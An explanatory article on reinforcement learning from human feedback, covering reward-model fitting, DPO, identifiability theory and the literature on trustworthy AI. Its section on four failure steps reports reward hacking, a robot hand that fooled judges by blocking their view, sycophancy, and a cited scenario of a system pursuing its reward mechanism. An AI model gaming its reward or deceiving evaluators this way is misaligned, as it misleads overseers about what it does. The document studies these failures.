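# Reward learning from human feedback, and whether the learned reward can be trusted

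## How a reward function is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs and pick the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict those choices and gives any output a numerical score, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system so that its outputs score well. AI companies adopted the method to turn language models, which by themselves only continue a text, into assistants that follow instructions. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the systems trained this way.

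The reward model outputs a number that serves as a proxy for what people want. How far that number can be trusted depends on how it is produced.

### Why people learn a reward instead of writing one

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Its policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), applies these terms to language models. The situation is the prompt $x$, the action is the response $y$, and the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model responds to $x$ with $y$. Many RLHF methods treat each prompt as a separate problem with one action and one reward, $r(x,y)$.

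In reinforcement learning, someone has to specify the reward. This is easy in chess, where the reward can be a point for a win. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) considers a harder case, a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write one. A rough formula can lead to behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it. Language raises the same difficulty. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Unlike a question about who is president, this has no right answer, though most readers will have a preference.

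Imitation is one way round the problem, but it needs somebody who can perform the task, and Christiano and colleagues wanted to cover tasks that people can't perform but can recognise when done well. People could instead score every attempt, but that would take too much of their time, because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a learned reward, people judge only a small sample (under 1% of the system's interactions in the 2017 experiments), and the reward model scores the rest.

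People compare outputs instead of scoring them because they struggle to score consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found this problem in early trials of fine-grained scoring, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, while tests on artificial tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. However, a comparison does not record how strongly the person preferred one output to another.

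### Sampling and comparing

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, ran the full procedure on OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model was the starting point for the later stages and also the reference policy, the fixed model that later training must stay close to.

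Next, the researchers sampled four to nine responses to each prompt and asked a contractor to rank them. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so this is much quicker than showing pairs one at a time. About 40 contractors ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts, most of them submitted by OpenAI's customers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. No scoring rule can reproduce every choice when people disagree this often, so the reward model has to predict the probability of each choice.

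### Fitting the reward model

The standard way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives an estimate of who will win. Fitting means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the response that the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one, training minimises the negative log-likelihood

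$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Suppose people compare responses A and B a hundred times and choose A 75 times. For a reward gap $d$ between A and B, the average loss is $-0.75 \log \sigma(d) - 0.25 \log \sigma(-d)$, which is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 0.75$. The odds of choosing A are then 3 to 1, and the gap is the logarithm of those odds, $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. If people had chosen A every time, the fitted gap would grow without limit. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

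If B also beats a response C in 75 of 100 comparisons, the two gaps add up to $\ln 9$, so the formula predicts that A will beat C in 90 of 100, even if nobody has compared them. People's actual choices may not fit this prediction. The comparisons also determine only the gaps between rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a gap of 1.10 is compatible with two excellent responses or two terrible ones. Researchers therefore set the zero by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted its scores so that summaries written by people averaged zero.

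A reward model is usually a copy of a language model with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. This lets it score responses that nobody has compared, which it must do because later training will produce many of them.

### Optimising the policy

In the last stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. Its target is not the reward alone:

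$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the trained policy produces, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the trained policy matches the reference policy, grows as the two diverge, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the reward must increase to offset a given increase in divergence. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only style.

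This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. For a given prompt the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is at its best, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The ideal result of RLHF is therefore the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

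If the reference policy produces A and B equally often, their reward gap of $\ln 3$ means that at $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy produces A three times as often as B, the same split as among the people who compared them. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1, so B almost never appears even though a quarter of the judges preferred it. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, but they had rescaled their rewards, so the comparison is loose. In practice, training only approaches the optimal policy. When they estimated the optimum for a small model, their trained policy still fell well short of it after two million samples, and more training closed most of the distance.

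Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to drop the separate reward model. Solved for the reward, the formula gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two responses to one prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone:

$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

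Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on this loss using stored comparisons, without reinforcement learning or sampling during training. Its reward is implicit, given by how much more probable the trained policy makes a response than the reference policy does. Liu and colleagues point out that DPO still assumes that a single scale of value underlies people's choices and that the Bradley–Terry model links that scale to the choices. Doubts about either assumption also apply to DPO.

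### From simulated robots to chatbots, and present use

The method combines older ideas. Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952, and Casper and colleagues trace the idea of inferring goals from choices to the economic theory of revealed preference. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to deep neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. People compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

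Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models two years later, using a version of GPT-2. After training on 5,000 comparisons to change the style of a text, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's at least 86% of the time. Summarization used 60,000 comparisons and went less well. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tried summarization again with larger models, closer supervision of their labellers and a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only by imitation. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the procedure to the full range of requests customers made to GPT-3. Their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

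A learned model of preferences is now one source of reward among several. When a program can check the result, such as a sum or a piece of code that must pass tests, developers can reward correctness directly, an approach called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Liu and colleagues treat this approach and feedback from AI judges as extensions of RLHF, which they still call a central framework for fitting language models to human preferences. RLHF remains in use where there is no correct answer to check against, and they mention politeness, tone and creativity as examples.

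Parts of a long research report can be checked, and other parts are a matter of judgement. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a language model to work with search tools and scores its answer to each question with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that question. A judge model marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the weighted result is the reward. The paper argues that concrete criteria leave less room for the judge's own biases. Someone still has to decide what goes into the rubric, and *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses a model trained on human preferences to write it. On one benchmark of research reports, an agent trained with these rubrics did better than agents trained with general rubrics written by people or with rubrics written by GPT-5. In this design, human comparisons influence the reward through the criteria.

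### Four steps at which intention can be lost

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model, or the policy. They also separate problems that better practice could fix from those they call fundamental, which nobody could overcome without abandoning RLHF. They place reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways that the people who set the reward did not intend, under the reward model. But it appears only once something optimises against that model, so it should be a separate step. That makes four steps between what people intend and what the system ends up pursuing.

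The first step in learning a reward is to turn the researchers' intention into human judgements, which may not match it. Ziegler and colleagues wanted good summaries but got "smart copiers". Their model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, yet labellers preferred its output to human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of cases. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is quick to verify. The researchers concluded that the labellers had been judging something other than the quality they had in mind. They also warned that testing with the same labellers cannot reveal this problem, since it shows only that the model fits those labellers' judgements. Instructions can also cause a mismatch. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritise helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness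 and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers cared about most. In other cases, judges cannot see what matters. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand that learned to move between the judges' viewpoint and an object instead of towards the object, because the two looked alike in a flat image. Judges may also reward sycophancy by favouring answers that flatter their views.

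Step two trains a reward model on the judgements. Even honest, careful comparisons can yield the wrong ranking. In an example from Casper and colleagues, actions of type A are always worth 1 to the evaluator. Actions of type B are worth 10, but the evaluator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise takes them to be worth nothing. The evaluator therefore values B at 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry fit puts A ahead by $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41. The same arithmetic applies when 60% of evaluators prefer A and 40% prefer B, so the fit ranks A higher and treats the minority's preference as noise. The reward model must also generalise to new judges and new responses. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. That is a small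 loss, though all of these labellers worked for the same project. New responses are harder, because many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons and disagree everywhere else.

Step three is optimisation, which trains the policy to produce responses that score highly on the reward model. The fitted reward is now a proxy reward, standing in for the true reward, which is the score a response would get if someone judged it exactly by what people intend. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses and badly wrong on a few odd ones, and optimisation favours the odd ones that it overrates. Under the formula for the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$, overrating a response by 2 units multiplies its probability relative to a correctly rated one by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. That is enough to make a one-in-a-million response the standard answer. Casper and colleagues report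 that language models trained without the KL penalty often drift into nonsensical text that still scores well.

Step four is the step from the reward given to the goal that the policy actually learns. Training adjusts a policy by what it does on the training prompts, so two policies with different goals earn the same reward if they act alike on those prompts, and nothing in the procedure favours the intended goal. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental problem, since a policy can become good at pursuing something that merely accompanied the intended goal in training, even if every reward it received was correct. They cite a scenario, proposed by other researchers, in which a system trained with RLHF comes to pursue the mechanism that hands out the reward. Any difference between the policies would show only in situations that training did not cover, and examining the reward model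 would not reveal it beforehand.

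## What trust and trustworthy AI mean in the literature

A system can go wrong at any of these steps and still look good to the people who trained it, so they may trust it when they should not. The literature distinguishes trust, a person's attitude towards a system, from trustworthiness, a property of the system, and either can exist without the other.

### Matching trust to what a machine can do

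Much of the early research on trust concerned autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews this research and defines trust as the attitude that a machine or another person will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. An operator can trust a controller and still not rely on it, for instance because there is no time to switch it on.

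Trust can be too high or too low. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call trust calibrated when its level matches the machine's capability. They define resolution as how much trust changes when capability changes, and specificity as how closely trust follows particular functions and moments.

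The specificity of trust matters for a reward model because the model may score tone well and factual accuracy badly. Any single level of trust would then be wrong for one of them. The model's scores can also become less accurate as training changes the policy's responses.

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. For a reward model, performance would be how often it predicts people's choices, process would be which features of a response raise its score, and purpose would be what its developers built it to measure. Lee and See report that trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. Much of the evidence for this comes from relationships between people, so it applies to machines only by analogy. Fragile trust can still be deserved, since people can lose confidence in a system that works.

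### Trust in a stated contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trust in an AI system is always trust that it will do something specific, which they call a contract. A person trusts a system to keep a contract if they believe that it can and accept being vulnerable to what it does. The system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can keep it. Trust requires risk. For example, a loan officer trusts a credit-scoring model only if she knows that a score could be wrong and that a default would do harm.

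Jacovi and colleagues conclude that, under this definition, trust in a model's correctness depends on being able to tell the correct cases from the incorrect ones. Suppose a credit model is right for 80% of applicants in one half of the population and 20% in the other. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin toss, but an officer who knows which half an applicant belongs to knows when to believe the model. By this standard, the 72.4% accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models is of limited use to someone deciding whether to believe a particular score.

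A contract also has to be the right one, because a reward model can be trustworthy as a predictor of its labellers' choices but not as a measure of what the researchers intended. For example, a model that perfectly predicted the choices of the labellers who preferred copied summaries would also have favoured copying.

In this account, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the user's trust would change if the system's ability to keep the contract changed and nothing else did. If a user trusts a medical tool because its interface looks professional, making its predictions worse would not change that trust, so the trust is unwarranted even if the predictions are good. Warranted trust is therefore a stricter standard than calibration, because trust that matches capability by luck is still calibrated.

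The distinction between trust and trustworthiness matters in practice for RLHF. If judges prefer confident wording, the policy will produce more of it, and users may trust the answers more even if the answers are no more accurate.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways to gain warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how a system reaches its decisions and finding that this matches one's idea of good reasoning, much as a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. A layperson can't gain intrinsic trust in a model for an expert task, even if the model is simple enough to read, because they don't know what good reasoning for that task looks like. Extrinsic trust comes from observed behaviour, like trust in a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. In practice it means trusting the evaluation, which can be an expert's opinion, data from real use, or a test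 set.

Evaluation with data requires that the data represent the cases that matter and have correct labels, that conditions not shift much afterwards, and that the metric capture the contract. RLHF makes all three harder to meet because labellers may miss something important, optimisation changes the responses that need scoring, and agreement with labellers, the usual metric, may not capture the researchers' intention.

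### Whether anyone can trust a machine at all

The philosopher Mark Ryan, in *In AI We Trust* (2020), objects that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. On some accounts of trust, the trusted party must be moved by goodwill, and on others it must be answerable for what it does. Ryan argues that AI has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility, so it fails both tests. AI can satisfy a thinner account, on which trust is a reasoned expectation that someone will perform, but he regards this as reliance under another name. He also worries that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. (Ryan's "reliance" is a kind of expectation, whereas Lee and See use the word for a behaviour.)

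Jacovi and colleagues accept part of Ryan's argument. They limit their account to systems to which the user attributes intentions, and they allow that trust in other automation may simply be reliance. Unlike Ryan, they make the distinction between trust and reliance depend on how the user sees the machine. They chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer, which addresses some of the worry about responsibility.

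For a learned reward, much of the dispute is about vocabulary. Trust and warranted reliance require the same evidence that the reward measures what people intend. Ryan's point about responsibility still holds, because even an accurate reward model is not answerable for its mistakes. A contract therefore has to name a person or an organisation that is responsible for them.

### The European and American lists

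Two official documents describe what trustworthy AI should involve. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines stating that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines turn this into seven requirements, which Jacovi and colleagues treat as a source of useful contracts. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, a voluntary guide for organisations. It also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems: they are valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

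The table matches the lists roughly. It gives examples of what a test of a reward model could cover and of what only an institution can supply.

| EU requirement | Nearest NIST items | Possible test of a reward model | Task for an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | No direct match | Do responses that accept correction score above those that resist it? | Give people the authority to intervene |
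| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Do scores hold steady when the wording changes but the meaning does not? | Prepare a fallback plan |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Do responses that expose personal data score lower? | Control access to the feedback data |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Which features of a response raise its score? | Publish documentation and tell users that they are dealing with a machine |
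| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Does the score change when only the group mentioned changes? | Consult the people affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No direct match | Very little, since the model scores one response at a time | Assess wider effects |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Very little | Allow audits and offer redress |

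NIST's first draft made a similar division, sorting the characteristics into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles, but the second draft dropped these classes, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). The boundary is blurred. Fairness can be tested only after someone chooses a measure, because, as Jacovi and colleagues point out, it has several formal measures and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

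The European requirements are still in use. The expert group built a self-assessment checklist on them in 2020, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to them as non-binding principles. The American list is under revision. In July 2025, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In February 2026, nine trade associations asked the Commerce Department to keep the core structure of NIST's framework, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). In August 2026, the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still described the revision as in progress. Sheh and Stanley (2026) of NIST, in a concept note titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, proposed a companion document on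 critical infrastructure.

AI developers often use a shorter list: a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues criticise these goals from a sociotechnical point of view, which considers the people and institutions around a system as well as the system itself. They argue that the goals conflict and that human feedback captures too little of human ethics to settle the conflicts. They also see a tension between making a system pleasant to use and avoiding deception. InstructGPT's labellers received different instructions for training and for evaluation, which shows how such a conflict enters the data. All three goals also describe only a model's responses, so they leave out oversight, audits and redress.

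### Trustworthiness in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly used the term for technical properties. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, divide it into robustness, safety and generalisability. A self-driving car should cope with disturbed camera images, avoid crashing both while it learns and after release, and drive in cities where it was not trained. Robustness has a standard formulation:

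$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{U \in \mathcal{F}}\; J(\pi, U).$$

Here $J$ is the policy's expected total reward, and $U$ is whatever is uncertain, such as the observations, the actions, the environment's response, or the reward. The goal is to find the policy that maximizes $J$ under the worst value of $U$ in the set $\mathcal{F}$.

The survey assumes that human preferences are given and discusses human feedback only at the end, as future work. The formula could still apply to a learned reward if $\mathcal{F}$ contained every reward function that fits the recorded comparisons about equally well. Its protection would then cover only the functions in that set. If every labeller favoured copied sentences, all the functions that fit their choices would favour copying too, and the set would not include the reward the researchers had in mind.

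### Costs, rewards and preferences

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) question whether preferences can serve as a reward at all. The mathematics of reinforcement learning grew out of control engineering, where an engineer writes down a cost, such as the energy a machine uses, and the best solution is well defined. Rewards, which come from an environment or a game, are less well defined. Preferences are even less so, because a model has to estimate them from past choices. In an undated post on his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert adds that costs and rewards are supposed to be fixed functions, so the same action in the same situation always gets the same value. But people's preferences change over time, for example because they come to like what they see often.

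The usual justification for putting preferences on a numerical scale is a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. If a person's choices among risky options satisfy certain conditions, there is a function $u$ such that the person prefers option A to option B exactly when $\mathbb{E}[u(A)] > \mathbb{E}[u(B)]$. One condition is transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Lambert and colleagues argue that measured preferences may violate transitivity, and that how an interface displays the options can affect the choice. The theorem also covers only one person's preferences, and impossibility results in social choice theory show that no procedure for combining many people's preferences can meet every reasonable standard of fairness. Some economists answer that these results can be avoided if one can compare how much different people gain or lose, but pairwise choices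 do not record that.

Lambert and colleagues also list assumptions that RLHF practitioners make without a theory to support them. One is that a reward model's preferences come only from the comparisons it is trained on, though the model starts as a language model and may keep biases from its earlier training. Researchers could check this by training different starting models on the same comparisons.

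These arguments identify assumptions in RLHF, but measurement is needed to show how much harm those assumptions do. RLHF also does not strictly need preferences to be rewards. Lambert and colleagues themselves prefer the name "reward model" because it describes a training target without implying an accurate picture of human values. A rough target may still improve a system's behaviour. They object that developers judge a reward model by how well the final product does, without examining the values in the reward model itself.

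### Leike and colleagues on establishing trust

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learned rewards as a general way to make AI systems follow their users' intentions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* rests the proposal on two assumptions:

1. Machine learning can learn users' intentions accurately enough.
2. For many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

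The first assumption, that systems can learn what people want, rests on two observations. Most people manage to learn what others want, and machine learning can capture other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labelled examples. The second assumption, that judging a result is easier than producing it, would let people train systems to do things they cannot do themselves. Leike and colleagues note that it fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is as hard as finding it. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce. This helps only if people can tell a correct explanation from one that is merely convincing.

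Leike and colleagues set aside the questions of whose preferences a system should follow and how to combine those of different people. They claim that their method is neutral on both questions as long as there is enough feedback. Lambert and colleagues reply that the burden of answering them then falls on whichever organisation builds a product with the method. In practice, a developer that fits one reward model to many people's choices has already combined their preferences in a particular way.

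Leike and colleagues say that complete trust in such a system's alignment with its user's intentions is impossible and unnecessary. They aim for confidence that a new system is more aligned than current ones. They hope for safety certificates, meaning evidence that would convince a third party. A certificate could be a score on a secret test held by an outside body, evidence about how a model works inside, or a proof that a computer can check. They describe five routes to trust.

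The main design choice is to learn the reward separately from the behaviour, which separates trust in the reward model from trust in the policy and lets researchers test the reward model by itself. In experiments on nine Atari games, where the true score is known, the learned reward tracked the score well in games such as *Beamrider* and badly in others such as *Breakout*. Experiments with a known true reward suit this approach because they show whether a design improves what people actually wanted. Leike and colleagues go further and say that understanding the reward reveals what the system is trying to achieve. That does not follow if the policy has learned a different goal, so trust in the policy needs separate evidence. They also suggest a design in which one part of the system writes a readable plan, which the user can approve before another part carries it out.

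Researchers can test the reward model and the policy on data kept out of training, in simulations, or against an attacker who tries to provoke bad behaviour. Such tests include reward model benchmarks and evaluations of trained models, such as the five-part trustworthiness test by Li and colleagues. Researchers can also investigate deployed systems, which shows how they behave in real use, but these investigations often come after the harm. Whether tests measure the right thing depends on the people who supplied the labels, so studies of human judges are relevant to testing as well as to the first assumption.

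**Interpretability** means explaining a model's internal workings in terms people understand, and the evidence for it comes from examining reward models directly. Leike and colleagues expect a reward model to be easier to interpret than a policy if judging a task is easier than doing it. This advantage may be small for language models, since the reward model is usually a converted language model.

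Formal verification can prove that a particular trained network has a stated property for every input in some range, which no finite set of tests can do. The proof covers only that finished network. By 2018, researchers had verified networks with just over a million parameters, while the smallest InstructGPT model has 1.3 billion. Someone must also state the property precisely. If a learned model supplies the statement, the proof is only as good as that model, and training a network to pass verification may teach it to exploit loopholes in the statement.

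A theoretical guarantee is a mathematical result about the learning method, so it could cover every system trained with that method. A typical guarantee gives the number of examples needed to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Leike and colleagues found a "dire lack" of guarantees for the usual deep networks and training methods. Standard guarantees also assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, and optimising against a learned reward breaks that assumption.

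## Theory: what human comparisons can and cannot reveal

Any guarantee about a learned reward depends on how much information the comparisons contain. Suppose people compared every pair of responses so many times that we knew the exact probability of each choice. A reward function is identifiable if no other reward function would produce the same probabilities, and partially identifiable if some others would but differ from it only in known ways. Collecting more data of the same kind does not make a reward function more identifiable.

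### Rewards that fit the same choices

The Bradley–Terry model leaves the zero point of the reward open, and the constant $c(x)$ that shifts it can be different for every prompt:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,A)+c(x)]-[r(x,B)+c(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big).$$

For a single prompt, the comparison probabilities determine the rewards of the responses up to the constant $c(x)$, because each probability corresponds to exactly one reward gap. The constant does not affect training. It adds the same amount to the objective for every policy, and in the formula for the optimal policy the factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$, so it cancels.

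Other uses of a reward model are less safe. A developer might block every response that scores below zero, or compare average scores on medical and legal questions to find a chatbot's weaknesses. Both uses depend on constants that the comparisons don't determine. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. The fit uses only the features on which two responses differ, so it can't determine the weight of a feature that all responses to a prompt share.

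Tasks with many steps leave more ambiguity about the true reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much by treating a source of data as a function that takes the true reward and returns the data that reward would generate. Two rewards are indistinguishable if the function returns the same data for both. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that matches the data leads to the same result, such as the same optimal policy.

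Suppose people compare whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the total discounted reward of each trajectory as its value. Skalse and colleagues prove that the comparisons then determine the reward of each step except in two respects. The reward of any step that no trajectory can reach is free. So is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\Phi$ is any function of the state that has the same value $k$ at every starting state. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs:

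$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0)=-k.$$

Every trajectory loses the same amount, so no comparison changes and neither does the optimal policy.

The unreachable steps matter if the system is later used in a different environment. If a coding agent learns its reward without internet access and then gets access, the comparisons have not constrained the reward for anything it does online. Skalse and colleagues note that when the reachable states differ greatly between the two environments, the learned reward depends mostly on the built-in tendencies of the learning algorithm.

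People's inconsistency helps with learning a reward. If they always chose the better trajectory, their choices would reveal only the order of the trajectories, not how much better one is than another. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* where the order is not enough. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that yields either $w$ or −10 with equal probability. A perfectly consistent judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing for every positive $w$. But the agent should take the gamble at $w=11$, when it is worth 0.5 on average, and refuse it at $w=9$, when it is worth −0.5.

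Under the Bradley–Terry model, we can infer $w$ from how often people make mistakes. A judge would prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if $w$ were 11, and about once in 8,100 if it were 9. Nobody will collect enough comparisons to see this difference directly, and the inference is valid only if people's mistakes follow the assumed formula. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

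The kinds of comparison people make also matter. Suppose an agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, and people compare only segments of equal length. Adding 2 to the reward of every step changes no comparison, but the agent now earns +1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose dramatically in their experiments. In their strongest result, Skalse and colleagues avoid it by letting judges compare segments of different lengths. Researchers often prevent the problem by making all episodes the same length.

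### Judging behaviour that has not finished

When people compare short clips, as in the 2017 experiments with simulated robots, researchers have to assume something about how they judge unfinished behaviour. The usual assumption is that people add up the reward within each clip, which Knox and colleagues call its partial return. For two segments $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ this gives

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau_1}r_t-\sum_{\tau_2}r_t\Big).$$

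Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour in a segment falls short of the best possible decisions:

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\mathrm{regret}(\tau_2)-\mathrm{regret}(\tau_1)\big),\qquad \mathrm{regret}(\tau)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

$V^*(s)$ is the total future reward that the best policy would earn from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is what it would earn if it first had to take action $a$. If the outcome of every action is certain, the sum simplifies to $V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big(\sum r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$, so regret depends on where the segment begins and ends as well as on the rewards within it.

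Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Two steps towards the destination and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose between them at random. The steps towards the destination have a regret of $-5-(-2-3)=0$, and the steps away have a regret of $-5-(-2-7)=4$. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the steps towards the destination 98% of the time, which seems much more likely.

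To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online to play a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned \$50, hitting a sheep cost \$50, and each step cost a small amount that depended on the road. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. The average loss on judgements held out from fitting was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the models typically assigned probabilities of about 54% and 57% to the answers people gave, compared with 50% for guessing. Regret describes these people's judgements better than partial return does, but it leaves most of their behaviour unpredicted.

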